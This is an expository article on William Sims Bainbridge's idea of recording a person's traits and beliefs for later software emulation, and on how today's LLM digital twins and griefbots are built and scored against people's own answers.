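# William Sims Bainbridge's personality capture and today's AI digital twins and griefbots

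## Bainbridge's proposal and who has drawn on it

William Sims Bainbridge is an American sociologist of religion who spent much of his career at the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research across the sciences. Alongside that work, he pursued a plan to record a person's traits, beliefs, memories and behaviour as data, so that software could later respond as the person would. He called the recording personality capture, and software that uses the record is a personality emulation. If the emulation continues after the person dies, the result is cyberimmortality, his term for surviving death to some degree through information technology.

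Many programs of roughly this kind now exist. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on vast amounts of text, can answer in the manner of a person the user describes. When the description comes from one real person's own data, researchers call the result a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a twin's task as answering new questions as that individual would, and says that something is always lost because no set of inputs captures a whole person. A griefbot is a chatbot that imitates a particular dead person. Morris and Brubaker (2024), in *Generative Ghosts*, list "deathbot" and "deadbot" as other names for it, and observe that someone else typically makes it after the death, from whatever the dead person happened to write. Bainbridge instead proposed that people record themselves for this purpose while alive.

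Some people who build digital twins and griefbots know Bainbridge's work, but the research groups behind the best-known digital twins seem to have developed similar methods independently.

### Copying the brain or recording behaviour

On July 20, 2006, Bainbridge lectured at a workshop in Lincoln, Vermont, hosted by the transhumanist movement Terasem. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. Terasem published the lecture as an article later that year. In it, Bainbridge (2006) distinguished two ways of transferring a personality to a computer, the neuro-structural and the behavioural.

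The neuro-structural approach maps the connections between the neurons of a brain. Engineers would then use the map to run the same nervous system on a computer, which is now usually called whole brain emulation, or as a template for growing a replacement brain or even an entire body. Bainbridge worried that scanning a living brain might destroy it, and that harmless methods such as magnetic resonance imaging might not reach the resolution needed to trace the connections. His deeper worry, which he offered "without complete confidence", was that the meaning of any one connection may depend on all the others. In that case, an unfinished map would reveal nothing about the person, and the method would be useless until the technology was fully mature and could copy a brain with perfect accuracy. He thought that was several decades away.

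The behavioural approach records what an observer can register from outside, such as words, actions and physiological reactions. Social and behavioural scientists had spent years developing methods for this, and computer science was adding more. Bainbridge granted that a complete behavioural record was beyond the technology of 2006, but he thought an incomplete one still had value because fidelity could improve gradually. He chose this approach largely for its timing and did not dismiss brain research. He reasoned that brain research would go ahead for other reasons, and that anyone interested in transfer could use its results later.

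Bainbridge reckoned that he had started twenty years earlier with *Experiments in Psychology* (1986), a small book that came with a disk of programs. One program repeated a classic Bell Laboratories experiment by Saul Sternberg on the short-term memory of an individual subject. Another was a simple two-person video game that drew on research into how cooperation and hostility arise. Documenting oneself by questionnaire also had a precedent. In *Identity Expansion and Transcendence*, Bainbridge (2014) pointed to the futurist FM-2030 (born Fereidoun Esfandiary), who organised his 1989 book *Are You a Transhuman?* around a long questionnaire that could document the reader's values and personality.

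### Recording now, emulating later

Bainbridge argued in 2006 that, in many areas, people could already capture aspects of personality much better than they could emulate them. He regarded this as good news because completed questionnaires and videos can be stored until software exists that can use them, perhaps decades later. People who were likely to die soon could therefore record themselves at once and leave reanimation to later engineers. If they waited for brain scanning to mature instead, they would leave those engineers nothing to work with.

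The argument also assumes that a record made before a working emulator exists will contain what the emulator needs. One of the same article's eight principles for efficient capture offers a safeguard (Bainbridge, 2006). It is a loop in which one captures an aspect of the personality, emulates it, evaluates the emulation, and uses the result to refine the capture. Bainbridge defended the apparent expense on the ground that the loop builds verification into the recording. But the dying could use the loop only in part, because the full version requires a working emulation and, to improve the capture, a living person to go back to. Where emulation lagged, someone who died in 2006 left an untested record that nobody could extend. LLMs have since made the loop practicable for the living, at least for what a person can put into words, but they don't fill the gaps in older records.

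Bainbridge believed that a combination of methods could already capture what he called core personality at an acceptable fidelity, for a sum that middle-class people in advanced societies could readily afford. Questionnaires were very cheap and covered many dimensions of core personality, and he expected fairly short stretches of video to be enough to give an avatar a person's posture, gestures and expressions. The work also demanded effort from the person, which he considered an ethical merit because it left the rich without a great advantage. He expected some people to enjoy the work enough to make it a pastime. He imagined an organisation called the Center for Personality Transfer that would manage the process, keep multiple secure copies of each client's archive and, in the long run, send copies to the stars.

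### Degrees of immortality

How faithful a copy must be depends on what the person wants to survive, and Bainbridge left that to the person's own self-image. He considered being well remembered by survivors the weakest form of immortality. A record made for this purpose should favour autobiographical episodes, beliefs that might serve descendants as advice, and expertise that later generations could use, and it needs no software to act on the person's behalf. People who identify with their deeds will also want their lines of action to continue through a software agent, robot or other surrogate that can act as they did. Bainbridge added that the technology might appeal to some religious believers, though his method does not depend on their beliefs. They might think that the soul leaps at death to the new home most similar to the original, which would be the successor that engineers had made.

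According to the publisher's description, *Personality Capture and Emulation* (Bainbridge, 2013) covers the simulation of personalities at increasing fidelity and raises the possibility of a collective immortality, in which people see themselves as parts of a larger culture that an information system preserves after they die. By then, Bainbridge was also proposing avatars of dead people that a living person controls, a form of survival that does not require autonomous emulation.

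A graded scale of this kind lets a project begin without settling whether a copy of a person is that person, but it leaves open who judges success. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, argue that personal identity is in large part a social construct, so whether someone survives a transfer depends heavily on whether other people keep treating the successor as the same individual. Their model is the Dalai Lama, whose identity passes from one body to another within a community that believes in the succession. Bainbridge's standard is based on what the person valued. A surrogate that continued a dead woman's work exactly as she wished would meet his standard, but could fail Bamford and Danaher's if her family and colleagues refused to treat it as her.

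### Terasem, Turchin and the mindfile

Terasem is the nearest thing to Bainbridge's imagined Center. Turchin (2018) reports in *Digital Immortality* that Terasem plans to combine sufficiently detailed data about a person, called a "mindfile", with future consciousness software, or "mindware". This is capture followed by emulation, with the added expectation that the result will be conscious. Two Terasem websites, LifeNaut and CyBeRev, have collected the data, and Turchin describes both as services for personality capture. The contents he lists include structured questions on religious, moral and political views, reactions to stock photographs, favourite and hated music, films and food, and the training of a chatbot. Much of this is standard in the social-science questionnaires that Bainbridge recommended as the best-developed and cheapest instrument.

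Bainbridge has long had personal ties to the movement. Besides the 2006 workshop, he attended Terasem meetings where the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil presented their books. In 2025, Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* published his article "Revival of Social Intelligence", which has a section on interviewing the deceased. The same issue included a progress report by Ruben Novoa on mindfiles and mindware.

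Terasem's term "mindfile" is also used outside the movement's own websites. *Recreation of EA pioneer Igor Kiriluk*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes an LLM agent that plays a dead member of the effective altruism movement. Its makers used about 2,000 pages of his private communications and 1,300 pages of scientific publications, plus memories, recordings and photographs that his mother supplied. They call the whole 4,000-page collection a mindfile. Most of it is writing he produced for other purposes, so it is less structured than the self-record that Terasem asks people to create.

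Alexey Turchin, who advises people on preserving themselves as data, drew directly on Bainbridge in his 2018 protocol for self-recording. One entry, headed "Bainbridge yes-no tool", is for a questionnaire of tens of thousands of yes-or-no items that could extract a lot of information quickly. Turchin also cites Bainbridge for the observation that doubts about personal identity stop many people from taking up the idea. The tool is marginal to the protocol, though, and the simplest version has no questionnaire. In that version, Turchin asks for a DNA sample, a memoir, recordings of important conversations and an archive of existing files.

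By the time LLMs arrived, even that connection to Bainbridge had weakened. In *Sideloading*, Turchin and Sitelew (2024) describe modeling a living person by giving an LLM a very long description and correcting it through the person's feedback. The correction step is close to Bainbridge's 2006 loop. They cite Turchin's own protocol and a 2012 paper by Terasem's founder, Martine Rothblatt, but nothing by Bainbridge, and they credit the idea of sideloading to Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*. Any influence Bainbridge had on their work was indirect.

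### Philosophers who cite him

Philosophers writing on survival after death have cited Bainbridge more often for the general idea than for his results. Of those covered here, Steinhart (2007) is the earliest and engages most with the method. In *Survival as a Digital Ghost*, he imagines a program with two parts: a "diary", a database of everything on record about a life, and an "animator", which tries to reconstruct the person's psychology from it. He cites a 2003 work by Bainbridge for the term "personality capture tools", and judges that the few in existence are primitive and little used. He cites it again for the questionnaires that people would routinely fill in to tune the ghost he projected for 2016.

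Steinhart's timetable takes the two approaches in the order Bainbridge gave, starting with behavioural tests. In the version for 2026, recorded choices in a kind of video game partly replace these tests, an idea close to Bainbridge's suggestion that games could capture habits of behaviour. Detailed models of the individual brain appear only in the version for 2056. Steinhart stressed that he was describing likely stages and that the precise dates did not matter.

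Bamford and Danaher cite two later works by Bainbridge, again alongside Rothblatt, for the proposal that information about an individual, including psychological self-analyses, could set the parameters of a generic humanoid robot and so reconstruct the person. They distinguish this from proposals to scan and simulate a brain, as Bainbridge himself does. They call all of these proposals highly speculative, but they made that judgment before LLMs, and it was about fully reconstructing a person, which is much harder than predicting someone's answers.

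*(Re)animating the ancestors* (Sparrow and Zhang, 2025) examines the use of "digital personality emulation", a phrase close to Bainbridge's own, in Chinese ancestor worship. Sparrow and Zhang cite other people when they explain how the technology works, pointing to LLMs, computer graphics and motion capture. They cite a 2014 work by Bainbridge on whether an emulation is a mere imitation or might eventually be a real human mind in a non-biological medium, and they cite him again alongside Rothblatt's hope of digital immortality. They think such emulations are very unlikely to be conscious.

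### Likeness without a known link

The digital-twin studies seem similar to Bainbridge's programme. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) had 2,058 Americans answer some 500 questions in four rounds, which took each person 2.42 hours on average. They then gave the answers to LLMs to predict how each person would respond to something new. The questions include 19 personality tests and measures of reasoning and economic preference. Toubia and colleagues name a published source for almost every instrument, the oldest from 1973. Bainbridge is not among those sources, and they do not mention him in their account of earlier attempts to simulate respondents.

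Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, combined surveys with two-hour spoken interviews that an AI conducted with 1,052 US adults. The first 33 works they cite, on the uses and faults of AI simulation, all date from 2022 or later, and none is by Bainbridge. Researchers who think their field began with usable LLMs have little reason to cite a 2006 lecture.

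Morris and Brubaker's history of technology and death runs from gravestones and spiritualist mediums to early web memorials and two chatbots, one that Ray Kurzweil made from his dead father's papers and one that the engineer Eugenia Kuyda made from a friend's text messages. They do not mention Bainbridge in it or cite him, but they expect people to follow a procedure very like his, creating their own "generative ghost" as part of end-of-life planning and adjusting its behaviour while they still can. They suggest that personality questionnaires might help to shape it, citing the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Park and colleagues, including Morris, test their simulations on the same survey.

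Some researchers in these groups may have read Bainbridge without citing him, but a common source seems the more likely explanation for the resemblance. Bainbridge took his instruments from survey research and experimental psychology, and the builders of digital twins drew on the same fields for their own reasons. Toubia and colleagues want a cheaper way to pilot experiments and test products, which doesn't require the twin to outlive the person it is based on.

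## Recording a personality: what to ask and what to collect

Before proposing a procedure, Bainbridge listed what there is to record about a person. He borrowed a rough classification from Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, psychologists known for their work on the Big Five, the standard five-trait model of personality. Bainbridge (2006) describes it as having five categories. Basic tendencies include genetics and broad traits. Characteristic adaptations are what a person has acquired, such as skills, attitudes, habits and social roles. Self-concept covers people's views of themselves, objective biography covers their overt behaviour, and external influences are whatever shaped their development.

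Questionnaires suit some of these categories much better than others. Psychologists have long measured traits by self-report, but a vocabulary test misses a person's voice and intonation, so Bainbridge also wanted extensive samples of speech and writing. Rare skills needed a different approach because it would make no sense to test everyone on a skill like piano tuning. Bainbridge, who held certificates as a professional tuner, thought that skill revealed something important about a person, including a special way of hearing. He suggested a short inventory of each person's unusual skills, followed by a close examination of each one.

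Habits were harder to record, because people may not notice that they twirl their hair or always walk home the same way. Bainbridge thought measuring them might require new techniques. He also considered long psychoanalytic interviews, which might reveal how someone deals with other people, but he found them inefficient and subjective, and they did not produce the numbers he wanted for an archive. He preferred the idea of a video game that would put the person in challenging situations and record what they did. LLMs can work directly from a transcript, so the lack of numbers is no longer an objection to interviews.

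### Where the questions came from

For attitudes and beliefs, Bainbridge could draw on existing surveys, such as the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies. Researchers had already put their questions to large numbers of people, often in random samples, so an archive could show how one person differed from the rest of the population. But he found standard questionnaires too short to capture an individual, and often badly worded.

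He therefore wrote thousands of his own items, based on other people's words. Bainbridge (2026), in *Transformation of Astronaut Intelligence*, describes how he made The Year 2100, a program about the future. An online survey had asked some 46,500 adults how the world would change over the next century, and about half wrote thoughtful answers. Bainbridge read all 10 megabytes of text, copied out just over 5,000 extracts and edited them into 2,000 predictions. He also took 4,000 statements of opinion from answers to open-ended survey questions for two programs called Beliefs. This method brings in concerns that a researcher might not have thought of, but everyone who uses the programs still answers the same questions.

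In *Unraveling Religion*, Bainbridge says the whole collection has 40,000 questions in ten Windows programs, which he offered as a free download. He seems to be counting answers, since the ten programs on his 2006 list of released software contain 20,000 items and the user rates each item twice. The items range from food preferences to connections between pairs of words.

Rothblatt has given a larger figure, over 100,000 statements. It may come from ANNE, a program still under development in 2006. ANNE would have asked for 20 emotional ratings of each of 5,000 events, 1,000 of them from the person's own life. That makes 100,000 ratings, but far fewer statements.

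### From the first visit to the yearly check-up

Nobody could answer all of this in one sitting, so Bainbridge proposed starting with "the core of the core" and adding detail over the years. He imagined a Center for Personality Transfer where the client would spend several days. Technicians would give tests, observe the client's behaviour under varied conditions, film speech and movement, and measure physical reactions to situations that provoke emotion. The client would answer questionnaires in the breaks between these more active sessions.

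For the first visit, Bainbridge recommended The Year 2100 and the first 500 items of Self II, a program with versions of the Big Five and similar scales. Together they require 5,000 ratings, which take about seven hours at five seconds each. He chose The Year 2100 partly because its predictions would get clients thinking about the future they hoped to experience.

Over the next few months, the client would answer more questionnaires at home and write down autobiographical memories. The Center would send back personal analyses to keep the client interested. Perhaps once a month, it would also send a program, like a simple video game, that took further psychological measurements. The client might then return each year for a check-up and for tests that needed special equipment.

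Each later visit could focus on one aspect of the personality, and Bainbridge divided the process into three stages. In the first, preparation, the person spends some weeks at home on questionnaires and meditations about that aspect. The second, which he called the marathon, is an intensive session at the Center that continues until the person has nothing more to add. In the third, consolidation, staff spend some weeks collecting any missing information, adding everything to the archive and storing copies at other sites.

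### Why each item gets two ratings

The most distinctive feature of Bainbridge's method is that people rate each item on two scales, which Turchin's name for it, the "yes-no tool", leaves out. In the Self programs, they rate how good it is for a person to fit a description, which records their values, and how well it describes them, which records their self-image. In The Year 2100, they rate how likely a prediction is and how good it would be if it came true. Software can then measure a person's optimism in twenty areas of life, or assemble a private utopia from the things they would love to see but don't expect.

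Bainbridge tried the format on a large group in 2011. With Rothblatt's support, Michael Clancy of Terasem adapted part of the software into an Android app. It used 100 short phrases by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, 20 for each Big Five trait. People rated each phrase from 1 to 8 for "good" and for "self", recording both answers with one tap on a grid. *Ideal Personalities* (Bainbridge, 2011) reported that 3,267 residents of the 50 US states had taken part within the first few days. Bainbridge used the same 3,267 respondents in a 2012 paper, and the total reached 5,081 before the questionnaire went offline.

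Bainbridge analysed the self-ratings of the first 3,267 respondents with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. When he set the number of groups to five, the result was essentially the Big Five. When he kept every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that it explains more variation than a single item would, he got 15. That rule tends to keep too many factors when a questionnaire is long, so the result is weak evidence that personality has 15 dimensions. It still supports his more modest point that five scores leave out much of what people reported about themselves.

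Two items from Bainbridge (2023), in *Consciousness and Culture*, show what the second rating adds. "Love order and regularity" averaged 5.7 for good and 5.6 for self, and the two ratings correlated at 0.54, so people who loved order tended to approve of it. "Worry about things" averaged only 4.9 for good but 5.8 for self, with a correlation of 0.19. People called themselves worriers more readily than they approved of worrying, and how much they worried was a poor guide to whether they approved. The two ratings share about 29 per cent of their variation for order and 4 per cent for worry (the squared correlations).

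An ordinary trait test uses only the self-rating. Suppose two women both give themselves a 7 for worrying, but one rates worrying 7 for how good it is because she thinks worriers catch mistakes, while the other rates it 2 and wishes she could stop. They get the same trait score, but an emulation of each should respond quite differently to a friend who tells her to relax. The survey can't show whether the extra rating makes emulations more accurate. Testing that would require comparing emulations built with and without it.

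Bainbridge also suggested comparing a person's two sets of ratings across all 100 items. He reads it as high self-esteem when people mostly claim the qualities they admire. It could equally be self-flattery, a problem he acknowledged. One respondent claimed to have 44 of the 100 characteristics very strongly. Bainbridge gave those 44 statements to ChatGPT, told it to answer as that person, and asked how it would react to being called neurotic. The chatbot described itself as open-minded, patient and composed, so the imitation reproduced any self-flattery in the answers. Bainbridge thought even untrue answers might represent values the person wished to live up to. He had proposed in 2006 that people who know the person well should also fill in the ratings, to give a more objective picture.

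The respondents were early users of phone apps, not typical Americans, and Bainbridge suspected that many belonged to an online transhumanist culture. Their average opinion of worrying may therefore differ from the wider public's, though this matters less for a method meant to record individuals.

### Sideloading: the most predictive facts first

Bainbridge gave everyone the same items and let the answers show how people differed. In sideloading, people choose which facts about themselves to give an LLM. Turchin and Sitelew recommend writing down at least 100 facts, and preferably 500, ranked by how well they predict the person's behaviour. Age, birthplace, nationality, gender and native language come near the top. A schoolteacher's name ranks low because it predicts little, and a phone number the person has forgotten has no predictive value.

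The order matters because the software uses core facts and ordinary memories differently. The core facts go into the prompt, which the LLM takes into account in every answer. Ordinary memories go into a separate store, which the software searches when they are relevant to a question. A missing memory does little harm, since people forget things too, but a missing core fact can distort everyday behaviour. A trivial memory placed among the core facts keeps turning up in conversation. The person also supplies chat logs as samples of style, a dated biography and a list of words they would never use.

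To correct the sideload, the person then asks it some typical questions and some random ones, and shows the more complex answers to a friend. If a fact is wrong, they add more facts. If the manner is wrong, they add samples of their writing or a rule such as "be less rude". Turchin got most of his results in about a month. He estimated that his sideload got 70 per cent of facts right but was only 20 per cent accurate in style and personality. He had written down roughly 1,000 pages of memories, and thought a good record would need 10,000.

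He found that the chatbots portrayed him as more aggressive and vulgar than he is, which he attributed to stereotypes about his age and nationality. He ranks both among the most predictive facts, but an LLM already associates many traits with them. A person using this method therefore needs to record how they differ from those stereotypes, which they may not know. The correction step can also change the person. Turchin and Sitelew warn that people may pick up their sideload's way of speaking, and they cite research in which conversations with chatbots induced false memories.

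### Structured answers, free text or passive traces

Messages, location records and audio recordings can capture habits that questionnaires and lists of facts would miss. Bainbridge welcomed such data as a by-product of other activities, and pointed to wearable systems that learned a user's usual destinations to help them plan. Turchin and Sitelew also advise recording conversations, but they doubt that constant recording can replace a written account, because many of the events that shaped a person happened long ago, in private or only in their thoughts.

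Passive traces also leave more for the software to infer. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) sets up two kinds of twin, one based on a user's own posts and the other on the user's Big Five scores. The first must infer personality from long, noisy, context-dependent text. The scores describe personality directly, which makes them easier to use, but they contain no events, opinions or turns of phrase.

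Free text can supply those, and by 2023 Bainbridge was recommending it as material for chatbots. He suggested using questionnaire items to prompt people to write or dictate memories of a few dozen episodes from their lives, such as a time when they found it difficult to get down to work. Evidence from LLMs supports relying heavily on free text. *Synthetic Personalities* reports that twins made from Park and colleagues' interviews were almost as accurate on the General Social Survey as twins that also had survey answers.

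The full record is also worth keeping, whatever its form, because later software can make a new summary from the original answers but can't recover them from a summary. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) notes that summarising interviews barely reduced accuracy in Park and colleagues' work, whereas a summary of the Twin-2K-500 answers did worse than the full set.

Questionnaires take the most patience. Bainbridge's 40,000 ratings would take about 56 hours at five seconds each, though the work needs no talent for writing and the person can stop at any point. Sideloading requires more judgement and, according to Turchin and Sitelew, an openness close to exhibitionism. Old messages are already written, but someone still has to sort them.

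Old messages also contain the words of other people, who may never have agreed to become part of the record. A sideload has a similar problem, since a full account of someone's life includes their family, friends and lovers. Its author can leave things out, though this makes it somewhat less accurate. Turchin and Sitelew suggest labelling the file as fiction and adding a few obviously false facts, so that the author can deny anything compromising. That may protect the author, but it adds errors to a record meant to outlast the only person who could correct them. Ratings on a scale reveal less about other people, though thousands of them still reveal a lot about the person who answered.

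People who have died usually leave only traces and writings, as was largely the case with Igor Kiriluk. Friends can write a list of facts for a sideload, as Turchin and Sitelew suggest, but the result will be much rougher without the person to correct it. Bainbridge's sister Barbara, who died in a house fire in 1965, left no questionnaires or comparable record of her behaviour, and he thought this was why AI could not emulate her.

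A few people who have since died answered questionnaires, though not with emulation in mind. In the public data of the 1993 General Social Survey, Bainbridge found an anonymous 83-year-old widow who is almost certainly dead now. She rated faith in God as very important, but not having to depend on others as even more important. He wanted to know what she thought of the space programme, but fewer than half of that year's respondents were asked about it, and she was apparently not among them.

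## Building the emulation and testing it against the person

Bainbridge wanted to base the emulator on software agents, which would save development costs. By 2006, computer scientists were developing agents that acted on a user's behalf, and such an agent has to incorporate many of the user's preferences. Bainbridge wanted to calibrate one to the profile in a person's archive. Repeating the steps of capture, emulation and evaluation would then improve both the agent and the record. He saw a precedent in user-centred design, where engineers test a product with its users, revise it and test it again.

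For the evaluation, Terasem planned to ask psychologists to compare the software with the person. Researchers who build digital twins instead count how many of a person's answers the software can predict.

### Terasem's panel of psychologists

Rothblatt (2010) reported in *Martine Rothblatt’s Lifenaut Project Featured in New Scientist* that Terasem was working with Bainbridge to capture personalities that software could later bring to life. Her 2012 paper described the Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment, in which people built mindfiles on LifeNaut and CyBeRev, each with about 500 participants in 2011. Chatbot software would use a mindfile to converse as its owner, and a panel of psychologists would compare the software with the owner's record over a year. Rothblatt holds that a successful emulation continues the person, but the panel could establish only that the software resembled the person.

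A year of comparison might reveal things that a questionnaire can't, such as whether the software's manner stays the same from month to month. But the psychologists' standard was the mindfile, so they couldn't notice what it left out. If a man never mentioned his temper in his mindfile, a placid emulation would still match it. The psychologists might also accept software generic enough to resemble almost anyone. To rule that out, Terasem would also need to show them software made from other people's mindfiles.

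The chatbots of the time were a more immediate obstacle. The experiment started with Jabberwacky, which replied with things people had previously typed to it, and an analogue of A.L.I.C.E., which matched the user's words against prewritten patterns. Such programs could repeat what a mindfile contained, but they could not infer the owner's views on subjects it didn't cover. Terasem has continued to extend the record, and in 2024 its journal published an article by Matthew R. Stevenson on new mindfile questionnaires at LifeNaut.

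### How an LLM answers for one person

The simplest way to make a digital twin is to put the person's record into an LLM's prompt. In the latest version of their study, Park and colleagues use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They instruct the model to answer exactly as one real survey respondent would, and give it that person's interview transcript, their answers to other survey questions, or both. Up to four new questions follow, each with its permitted answers, and the model picks one answer to each. The model itself doesn't change, so the same LLM can emulate a thousand people in turn.

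The alternative is fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights using examples. In these studies, researchers fine-tune one model on many people's answers, rather than a separate model for each person, and still give it the individual's record in the prompt.

LLMs differ from the early chatbots mainly in that they fill gaps in the record with what they have learned about people in general. Park and colleagues give the example of a participant who mentions being enrolled in school. The interview doesn't cover whether she has a supervisor at work, but the model can infer that a full-time student probably has no job and therefore no supervisor. In a check of 200 participants, the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring it for about another four in ten. For the remaining half, the model had to rely mostly on its general knowledge of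 people.

This ability lets an LLM produce a fluent emulation from little information about a person, but it makes the emulation harder to test. The model may answer correctly because it has captured something specific to the person, or only because the person is typical. Researchers therefore compare a twin's answers with baselines, which are predictions made with less information about the person or none.

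### Scoring a twin against the person's own consistency

People don't always repeat their own answers, so a twin shouldn't be expected to match them perfectly. For Twin-2K-500, Toubia and colleagues held out 88 questions from 16 experiments on judgement and bias and a study of 40 purchase decisions. They gave the twins the rest of each person's answers, and later asked the people the held-out questions again. On a yes-or-no question, a prediction scores 1 if it matches the person's answer and 0 if it doesn't. On a scale, it loses points in proportion to its distance from the person's answer, so a prediction of 6 for someone who answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833.

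On this measure, the people's second answers matched their first with 81.7 per cent accuracy. The twins, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, reached 71.7 per cent, or about 88 per cent of the test-retest figure. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) adds that the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that the experiments measured. Sensible guessing alone would account for some of the 88 per cent, so the figure is not the share of a personality that the twin has captured.

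Park and colleagues' results separate the two better because they include scores for guessing. They counted exact matches on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, after removing 27 that the interview had largely covered. Guessing at random gives 35 per cent. Choosing the sample's most common answer to each question gives 59.3 per cent, without distinguishing between any two people. Twins given only a person's demographics scored only slightly higher, at 60.4 per cent. Those given the interview scored 69.4 per cent, and those given both the interview and survey answers scored 72.8 per cent. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they matched 79.5 per cent of their own earlier answers.

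People's own consistency was 20.2 percentage points higher than the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. The best-informed twins closed 13.5 points of that gap, or two-thirds, while twins given only the interview closed half and those given only demographics closed about a twentieth. So on this survey, a record of a few hours makes an LLM answer like a particular person.

*Synthetic Personalities*, from June 2026, still cites older scores for this study, giving accuracy relative to test-retest consistency as 0.83 for interviews, 0.86 with surveys added and 0.74 for demographics alone. Those figures come from an earlier version, whose first analysis used GPT-4o. Dividing the averages in the latest version gives about 0.87, 0.92 and 0.76.

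Opus 5.5 did much worse when Park and colleagues tested it on decisions about real money. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much to entrust to a stranger, and every choice was scaled from 0 to 1. The best-informed twins were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. When participants played again, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. The model seems to have relied on its defaults. With no information about anyone, it sent half of its money in the trust game. Twins with a full record, including hours of self-description, still sent only 52 per cent on average, while the real participants sent 68 per cent.

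### High accuracy with little individuality

The results least favourable to digital twins come from a much wider range of questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The researchers put the same questions to the twins, which ran on GPT-4.1. Each twin had its own person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

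| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Share of the distance from random to perfect | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no LLM) | 0.629 | 0% | 0.001 |
| None (LLM only) | 0.734 | 28% | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 32% | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 32% | 0.197 |

The full twin's accuracy was 0.748, while random answers score 0.629. The twin therefore gained 0.119 of a possible 0.371, or about a third of the improvement needed for a perfect score. Since nobody answers with perfect consistency, the highest attainable score is lower than that, and the twin's share of the attainable improvement is larger. But the same correction would also raise the share for an LLM that knew nothing about the person, which was already 28 per cent. Adding hundreds of the person's other answers to their demographics raised accuracy by 0.002, which was not statistically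 significant.

The full record did improve the correlation, from 0.145 to 0.197. For each outcome, the correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins that did so. The twins therefore reflected the differences between people, but only weakly.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) works out how much individuality there is to find by splitting each answer into four parts: the average answer to the question, the person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others, the person's lasting view on that particular question, and noise. Suppose people rate gardening 50 out of 100 on average, and a woman rates it 70. Of the extra 20 points, 4 might come from her tendency to rate everything higher than most people do, 12 from her lasting fondness for gardening, and 4 from the sun being out that day. A good emulator should find the 12 points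 that reflect her fondness for gardening, but none could predict the 4 that came from the weather.

Ahn and colleagues used the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 to estimate that 61 per cent of the variation around the average in people's answers was stable and 39 per cent was noise. Almost all of the stable part consisted of views on particular questions. The twins recovered about a tenth of the variation in those views, whereas people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent. Most of what the twins missed was therefore a lasting feature of the person.

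In all four public datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer for everyone scored better than the LLM, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The comparison is unfair to the twins because the average comes from other people's answers to the same question, which the twins never see. But it shows how well a prediction can score while ignoring the individual. The twins did reflect the individual to some extent. When Ahn and colleagues swapped Peng and colleagues' twins between people, the small link between predicted and actual individual differences almost disappeared.

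Newer models did not help on these questions. Ahn and colleagues analysed 18 of Peng and colleagues' studies and found that GPT-4.1 explained 4.4 per cent of the variation around the average answer. None of the other models and settings they compared did better, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. An ordinary statistical regression trained on other participants' answers explained 9 per cent using the same records, so the records contained information that the LLMs were not using, at least without such examples.

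These findings seem to contradict those of Park and colleagues, whose best-informed twins clearly beat the most common answer. Those twins also agreed with the real person more often (73 per cent) than with an Opus 5.5 given no information about anyone (64 per cent). A stronger model may be part of the reason, but it is probably not the main one, because Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model with downloadable weights, reached 69.0 per cent with the same interviews and surveys.

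The kind of question probably matters more. The General Social Survey's questions are about politics, religion and family, which the interviews and the other survey answers cover at length. Nothing in the record matched the economic games as closely, and on those the same Opus 5.5 twins did no better than the average. Ahn and colleagues found a similar split within Twin-2K-500, where the twins captured far more individuality on ten questions about support for policies than on 29 other questions. In *Synthetic Personalities*, twins from a German household panel answered held-out questions from the same panel, and the correlation across people reached 0.590, three times the figure in Peng and colleagues' new studies.

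A person's unusual traits are also harder to reproduce than their ordinary ones. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to create digital twins of Dutch people from their earlier answers and predict what they said in 2023 and after. The twins did best on questions that most people answer alike and for people with common patterns of answers, and worst for people with rare ones. The choice of model made comparatively little difference.

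*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* reports the same weakness in older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which used a person's social media posts to try to complete a personality test. The models often gave scores near the middle of a trait, even for people whose real scores were very high or very low. Their average error could still look low because most people do score near the middle. A market researcher may be able to tolerate this, but in an emulation meant to preserve one person, the unusual answers may matter most to the people who knew that person.

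### Getting more out of the same record

If records contain more than LLMs extract from them, preparing the records better might help. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) had an LLM search for the survey answers most relevant to whether someone would buy a product. It chose seven, four about restraint in spending and three about a taste for distinctive brands, and wrote rules for when each group should count. The researchers refined the rules on 20 people and 20 products, then tested them on 30 other people and 20 other products.

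With only those seven answers and the rules, the small model GPT-5.4-nano correctly predicted 62.3 per cent of choices, compared with 57.3 per cent when it read the whole survey. The gain was slightly larger when the researchers scored the same predictions against the participants' second round of answers. The full-size GPT-5.4, reading the whole survey, did not reliably beat the small model with the rules. Participants repeated 85 per cent of their own choices, so a gap of more than 22 points remained.

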